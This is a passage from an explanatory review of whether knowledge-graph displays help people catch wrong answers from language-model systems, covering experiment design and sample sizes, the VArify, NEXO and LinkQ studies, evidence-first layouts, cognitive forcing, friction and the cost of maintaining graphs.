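A decisive experiment would give everyone the same answers and sources, and randomly give some people a real knowledge graph as well. The graphs should sometimes be faulty, because real ones are. Raees and Papangelis describe earlier work that treats the correctness of an explanation separately from the correctness of the answer, and the same idea gives four cases here:

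| Answer | Graph | Example | Sound decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Shows the facts behind it | Bob, the Mona Lisa and Leonardo | Accept |
| Right | Misses the evidence | A true claim about ginkgo marked "unsure" | Accept |
| Wrong | Shows the false fact behind it | "Pineapple contains ozone" | Reject, after opening the source |
| Wrong | Hides the false fact | Other, true facts about pineapple | Reject, with no help from the graph |

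If a graph helps in the third case and misleads people in the fourth, its overall effect depends on how often each occurs. Suppose it lowers over-trust by 15 points when it exposes an error and raises it by 15 points when it hides one. It would then increase average over-trust if it hid more than half of the errors.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Recruit people who would use such a system at work, for example pharmacists answering questions about medicines. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.
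2. Record first and final answers, sources opened and time taken, as a comparison with tables or citations would, and pay a bonus for right answers.
3. Ask half of each group to rate their trust after every answer. The other half would show whether being asked makes people more careful.
4. Repeat this over several weeks, with about one wrong answer in 20, and let people find out about some of their mistakes.

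Advocates of showing the graph would be right if people accepted fewer wrong answers and didn't reject more right ones. If trust ratings rose equally for right and wrong answers, the experiment would also show that ratings are a poor substitute for counting how often people accept or reject each kind.

### How many people it would take

Suppose people without the graph accept 60% of wrong answers, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45%. They want an 80% chance of finding it and use the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is:

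n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary, and the last term is the square of the difference. Two groups would need about 340 people in total. A study comparing no graph, a graph that exposes the error and a graph that hides it would need three groups, or about 510 people. If the true fall were only 7.5 points, each group would need about 680 people.

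The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants. An experiment of that size would have about a 76% chance of detecting the 15-point fall with two groups, but only about a 59% chance in any one comparison with three groups.

### Why rare errors are harder to study and to learn from

Even with only one wrong answer per person, the experiment grows quickly as systems improve:

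| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers per wrong one | Total answers for 340 people | Chance of no error in a person's first 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 1,700 | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 6,800 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 34,000 | 61% |

At a minute per answer, the last row adds up to more than 560 hours of people's time. Researchers could save most of it by showing more errors than the real system makes, but people who see errors often are likely to become more careful. Placing one wrong answer after a long run of right ones would be better, even though it takes much more time. Under-trust is much easier to measure, because almost every answer is a right one that people might reject.

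When errors are rare, people also have little chance to unlearn a habit of accepting everything, because to do so they have to accept a wrong answer and later find out that it was wrong. Suppose people discover a third of the errors they accept. Someone who accepts everything will then discover an error about once every 15 answers if the system is wrong one time in five, but only about once every 300 if it is wrong one time in 100. They will usually learn from experience that checking was a waste of effort.

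People who don't check a language model's answers will often be right not to. If checking an answer takes a minute, catching a single error among 100 answers takes 100 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the error would do serious harm. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people do weigh effort against benefit in this way, but note that few studies follow reliance over time. A graph could strengthen the habit of not checking if it looks much the same beside the one wrong answer as beside the 99 right ones.

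## Choices in designing a graph display and what each costs

Every part of a graph display takes time to read, and readers gain less from that time when the system makes fewer mistakes. Designers therefore have to decide which parts are worth including. Lee and colleagues give the fullest account of such decisions for a knowledge graph. They watched people check answers from FoodAtlas in a plain interface, designed VArify to fix the problems they saw, and then watched six food scientists use it.

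### Checking answers against two tables

The plain interface had a chat window and two tables. One table listed the names the system had recognized in the question, with the FoodAtlas entry it had matched to each. The other listed the retrieved triples. Someone who asked why spinach is good for gout could see from the first table that the system had matched gout but missed spinach.

Five students tried this interface, two from food science and three from computer science. Each spent about an hour on three quiz questions, such as which food is bad for edema, while thinking aloud. Lee and colleagues planted errors by changing how the system worked:

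- It chose at random among the three closest matches for a name instead of taking the best one.
- Its prompts swapped the meanings of positive and negative correlation with a disease, so a helpful food could come out as a harmful one.
- It asked more sub-questions than usual, some of them redundant.
- It shuffled the labels that showed which sub-question each reply belonged to.

The tables still displayed the matches and triples, and the students knew that answers might contain errors, but they started with the answer and looked for rows that agreed with it. One student was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information". Another skipped checking when an answer matched what they expected, and a third accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

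The tables also made paths hard to follow, because the two triples that connect a food to a disease could be far apart in a long list. Some students assumed that a name that appeared often must be important, or that the top rows were the most relevant, although the system had sorted the rows by type of relation.

These observations can't give an over-trust rate. The planted errors were partly random, so each student saw different ones, and nobody used a different interface for comparison. Lee and colleagues treat the resulting requirements as design hypotheses.

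### What VArify changed

VArify reverses the order, showing the graph and a few bullet points summarising what it retrieved from FoodAtlas before it shows the answer. The answer stays hidden until the reader ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the summary and checked the graph for errors. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think or look before they can accept an answer.

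VArify's graph has three columns, for diseases, chemicals and foods, and every path between a food and a disease passes through a chemical. To reduce clutter, the display starts with related foods and chemicals in groups and bundles the links between them. The reader can open a group to see its members, select a food to see its details, and open a relation to read the sentence it came from.

VArify also lets readers correct the retrieval. A panel lists the sub-questions, the entry matched to each name and the results. Readers can delete a sub-question, choose a different match or remove an entry, and then have the system write a new summary and answer.

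### What the food scientists caught

Five graduate students and one senior researcher each used VArify for about an hour. Lee and colleagues planted no errors this time, but the live system, which ran on GPT-4o, made some. Participants caught the unsupported mention of honey, the wrong match for "heart disease" and the false claim about curcumin in blueberries. Two also thought the graph linked suspiciously few foods to heart disease and noticed that it left out doses and concentrations.

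Prior knowledge helped participants catch most of these errors. The participant who investigated the blueberry claim already found it improbable, and said of following paths through the graph, "I kind of knew the answer already". VArify gave people a better way to investigate their doubts than the two tables had, but there is little sign that it prompted doubts in people who had none.

Hiding the answer had mixed results. One participant searched the graph before ticking the box, as Lee and colleagues had intended. Another found the delay confusing because the summary seemed unrelated to the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

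The paper doesn't report how many errors there were to find, so we can't tell how many the participants missed. It also reports no measurements of time or workload. On a seven-point scale, participants gave median ratings of 5.5 for having tried to verify the answers and 5 for being able to do so. Their median rating for comfort with using the system without checking was 4, the midpoint, even though they had just spent an hour with a tool built for checking. Lee and colleagues state that these findings don't establish that VArify reduces over-reliance.

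### What nobody could check

Lee and colleagues sort information by whether the system retrieved it and whether the reader already knows it:

| | The system retrieved it | The system didn't retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader knows it | Compare the graph with what they know | Notice the gap, then inspect the sub-questions and matches |
| The reader doesn't know it | Open the source and judge it | Nothing on screen prompts a check |

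The last cell is the most serious. Grapefruit can interact dangerously with some heart medicines, but FoodAtlas has no relation for such interactions, so an answer about good foods for heart patients might never mention this. A pharmacist would notice the omission, but someone who had never heard of the interaction would see a tidy graph and have no reason to look further. Opening every source on screen wouldn't help, because those sources support other facts.

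A clearer drawing can't show a fact that is missing from the graph. Finding that fact requires another source or another person. PaperTrail's red cards help somewhat by marking relevant claims that an answer left out, but only claims from papers the system already has.

### Which choices have comparisons behind them

Lee and colleagues didn't compare VArify's layout with any other, and most design advice for knowledge graphs also rests on observation or judgement. The controlled comparisons used other tasks.

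| Choice | Common recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Table or node-link diagram | A table for lists, a diagram for paths | Observation and judgement |
| Evidence before or after the answer | Before | Comparisons using product reviews and health claims, with mixed results |
| Everything at once or in stages | An overview first, details on request | Judgement, plus a comparison of ways to show sources |
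| One confidence score or separate signals | Separate signals | Judgement |
| Read-only or editable | Editable | Observation |
| One display or several | Different displays for experts and newcomers | Observation |

### Table or node-link diagram

LinkQ's users preferred a table to a drawing of the results, so Lee and colleagues began with tables but found that people lost track of paths in them. An eye-tracking study adds to the case for diagrams. *NEXO*, by Shahriari, Whorton and colleagues, describes a system for comparing things in a knowledge graph. It has a chat panel, a node-link diagram, and a summary panel that changes with the question. For example, the summary panel shows bar charts for numbers and a table for neighbourhoods.

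Thirteen people with backgrounds in computing used it to judge 18 statements about researchers and their papers while wearing an eye tracker.

| Task | Example | Correct judgements | Viewing time spent on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare values | Does one author have more citations than another? | 91.2% | 49.5% |
| Compare paths | Is an author's shortest path to one researcher longer than to another? | 78.2% | 51.7% |
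| Explore neighbourhoods | Is one author directly connected to more papers than another? | 92.3% | 65.0% |

People evidently look at a graph when the question is about connections, but they may look for a long time either because the graph is useful or because it is hard to read. Participants did worst at comparing paths, the task a diagram should help with most, and guessing would have got about half of those statements right. The study had no group without the graph, so it can't show whether the graph helped.

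Participants' attention also shifted as they explored neighbourhoods. They spent 77.6% of the first third of their time on the graph, then turned increasingly to the summary panel. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that the graph became harder to manage as more of it appeared. Participants may also have finished exploring and gone to the summary to confirm what they had found.

For simple comparisons of values, five of the 13 said a short summary was enough. One of them looked at the graph only to see where the numbers came from and to make sure the system "wasn't hallucinating". For such questions, a designer could reasonably show the table or summary first and keep the graph one click away. One LinkQ user told Li and colleagues that the drawing of results would be more useful if it went beyond the table by adding related facts that nobody had asked for.

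### Evidence before or after the answer

The argument for showing evidence first is that people judge later information by what they have already seen. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people who rated four Amazon products. Everyone saw a product description, then customer reviews and an AI summary of them, in one order or the other. Whichever came first anchored people's opinions. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from the summary, but not the other way round. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary influenced them.

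The product experiment supports putting evidence before the answer, but it had no right answers, so it shows what sways people but not what helps them find errors. It also reveals a weakness in VArify, whose readers first see a summary written by a language model. That summary may leave out or distort what the system retrieved, and Lee and colleagues recognize that it could itself anchor readers' judgments. Starting with the triples or the source sentences would avoid this, but people would have more to read.

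*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports a second, less encouraging experiment, in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. One group saw an AI's verdict straight away, another had to study evidence and make a judgement before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources. In a test straight after practice, people with the AI's help got 92.1% of claims right if they saw the evidence first and 88.6% if they saw the answer first. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00).

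The AI in that study was always right, so the study couldn't test whether seeing evidence first helps people reject a wrong answer. Research on cognitive forcing addresses this, with mixed results. The review in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that making people commit to a judgement first, or withholding information, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

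The effect of the step seems to depend on what it asks people to do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task, along with its draft. Before seeing the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan took for granted, another considered what would happen if a key step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental load, though people thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Doing both was no better than answering the questions about assumptions alone.

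VArify's sub-questions are also a kind of plan, and they contain assumptions. Asking "Did you mean pulmonary heart disease?" would point the reader to one of them, whereas a reader who ticks the box only promises that they have checked. Nobody has compared the two on a knowledge graph.

### How much to show at once

*Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) presents a knowledge graph of 308,802 claims from 31,741 research papers. Like VArify, its interface shows an overview first and details only on request, an approach called progressive disclosure. Readers start with broad relationships between concepts and work down to single claims and the passages behind them. Participants in Wang and colleagues' design sessions for Graphionale complained about too many nodes and asked for the same approach.

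The drawback is that readers may never reach the details. In VArify, a bundled line shows only that some link exists between two groups, not how many links there are or how certain they are. The words "treated with ozone", which expose the false claim about pineapple, appear only after the reader selects pineapple and opens the relation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never clicked a source.

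Designers could put a short excerpt from the source on the first screen instead. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking answers, none of them a graph. They gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles, with about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer.

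The paper gives overall accuracy and acceptance. Over-trust follows from these, because accepting a wrong answer raises acceptance and lowers accuracy:

over-trust = ½ + (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ (2 × share of answers that are wrong)

| Support | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Over-trust (calculated) | Under-trust (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
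| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The explanation was quickest to use, but people who had it missed far more errors and trusted the AI's answers more. The paragraphs took over a quarter less time to use than the full article, with no significant loss of accuracy. On answers that drew on several parts of an article, people did somewhat worse with the paragraphs than with the full text, though this could be chance. Irons and colleagues conclude that tools for finding evidence are safer than tools that also recommend a decision.

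An excerpt beside each triple is therefore a sensible default, but it takes time to check. If checking a fact takes as long as checking one of these answers, checking six with excerpts would take more than three minutes. The best choice also depends on how often the system errs. If it were wrong only once in 20 answers and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 84% with the paragraphs, 90% with the full article and 95% with the explanation, because the first two led people to reject more right answers. The researchers also left out cases in which participants hadn't opened the evidence, so these figures apply only when people open it.

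### One confidence score or separate signals

A single score is quick to read and can help people judge how much to trust a model. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on estimating house prices in which showing the model's confidence improved the calibration of people's trust. That model made one kind of prediction, but an answer from a knowledge graph can fail in several unrelated ways. Lee and colleagues decided against a score for VArify because they had no number that covered all of these failures.

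Suppose an answer depends on a correct match for a name, two true triples and a sound inference from them. If each of the four were independently 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

But VArify doesn't have these probabilities. Its name-matching score compares only spelling, so it can't show whether the user meant "heart disease" or "pulmonary heart disease". NEXO uses a similar score to correct names automatically when the similarity reaches 0.8, a threshold its developers chose by trial. This works well for typing errors in authors' names, but it would be riskier for diseases.

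VArify instead shows the match, the triple and the source sentence. This is more transparent, but readers must weigh the three themselves, and a newcomer may not know that a poor match matters more than a missing synonym. One compromise would be a separate warning for each kind of problem, but researchers have not yet tested any such compromise on a graph display.

### Read-only or editable

A user who finds a fault in a read-only display can only reject the answer or ask again. Eight of LinkQ's 14 users worked with the model to correct a query, often starting from ready-made prompts. In the VArify study, the participant who corrected the match for "heart disease" got more results and said they made "so much more sense now".

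But a result can make more sense either because it is right or because it is closer to what the reader expected. VArify doesn't check people's edits, and Lee and colleagues warn that a bad edit can carry through to the new answer and reinforce a mistaken belief. Someone who kept deleting whatever looked wrong could end up with a graph that matched their beliefs and a fluent answer based on it. Keeping the original beside the edited version would at least make the change visible.

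The way a system reruns the question after an edit affects how easily people can tell what the edit changed. VArify calls a language model again to write a new answer, so some of the wording may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. NEXO lets people edit its interpretation of the question, including the type of comparison, the names and the length of a path. It then runs the analysis with ordinary code, without asking the model to interpret the question again, so any difference in the results comes from the edit. Shahriari and colleagues didn't test how much the editing contributed. Their participants needed only 1.1 to 1.4 queries per statement, so they may rarely have had much to correct.

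### One display or several

Newcomers using LinkQ got little from the query graph, and one wanted only an answer and a source to click on. This is a good reason to leave the query graph closed by default, but nobody has tested whether newcomers make better decisions without it.

Sorting people into experts and newcomers is also difficult. The VArify participants who found problems used their knowledge of food, not of graphs. A chemist who has never seen a query may be better than a database engineer at catching a false triple but worse at catching a bad query. People's needs also change with practice. Some LinkQ users liked the diagram of the system's steps but expected to need only a short version once they knew the system.

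NEXO adapts its display to the question instead of the person, showing bar charts, parallel paths or a tree. This avoids guessing anyone's expertise, but participants still had to work out for themselves which panel to use and when. Each additional view is also more for people to learn and developers to maintain.

### Friction that people learn to click past

A tick box, a delay or an extra question is useful only if people spend the added time on the evidence. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made people draft their own reply before seeing the model's, and another made them hold down four keys to read the response. All six increased people's workload and the time they took, and made them feel that the result was more their own.

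Friction helped people when it kept them working on the content, but hindered them when they had to concentrate on satisfying the interface. One of Chen and Gero's designs required prompts of at least 20 words, and they also had to block repetition because people could use it to reach the minimum. A reader can get past VArify's box with a single click. Lee and colleagues foresaw this, so they showed evidence during the pause, but a reader can still tick the box without looking at it.

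An hour-long session can't show how people will behave after the hundredth answer. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. Its own participants saw warnings about AI risks for about a week, and it calls for longer trials. It also recommends saving interruptions for serious concerns and letting people control how often they appear. VArify interrupts before every answer. A system could instead interrupt only for a specific reason, such as an empty result or a weak match for a name, but it would then give no warning of errors it couldn't detect.

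The effort of reading a graph limits how useful any of these designs can be. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided. People are unlikely to make much use of a graph that takes longer to read than the source paper.

### Building and maintaining the graph

A display also needs a graph, and building one is probably the largest cost for most organisations. To build Atlas, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues searched for research on people and AI and found 243,378 works. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 40,148. The team obtained the full text of 32,470, and 31,741 of those yielded claims. The model went through each paper twice, first to list its findings and then to turn them into structured claims. Even at one call per abstract and two per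 paper, that comes to more than 300,000 calls to the model.

The system then had to recognize different names for the same thing, such as "college student" and "tertiary student", and arrange the concepts into hierarchies. If it merges too few names, evidence on one subject is scattered across several nodes. It can also merge names for different things, which is the mistake that gave *Interstellar* the wrong release year. This work has to continue as new papers arrive.

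In *Knowledge Graphs*, Kellogg (2026), an AI architect, objects that knowledge graphs often need highly trained experts to design their categories, that the design always leaves out something that matters to somebody, and that language models keep improving without that effort. But Kellogg has come to use graphs for work that has to be complete and repeatable, such as tracking every development in a field, because models alone are inconsistent at it. Kellogg's own graph stores observations instead of facts and determines what is true only when someone queries it, so it can keep two conflicting reports and show both.

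Maintaining the graph includes correcting the errors readers find. A reader who removes pineapple from an answer in VArify changes only that answer. The false triple stays in FoodAtlas, and the next person to ask the same question may get it again, unless someone collects such corrections, checks them against the papers and updates the graph.
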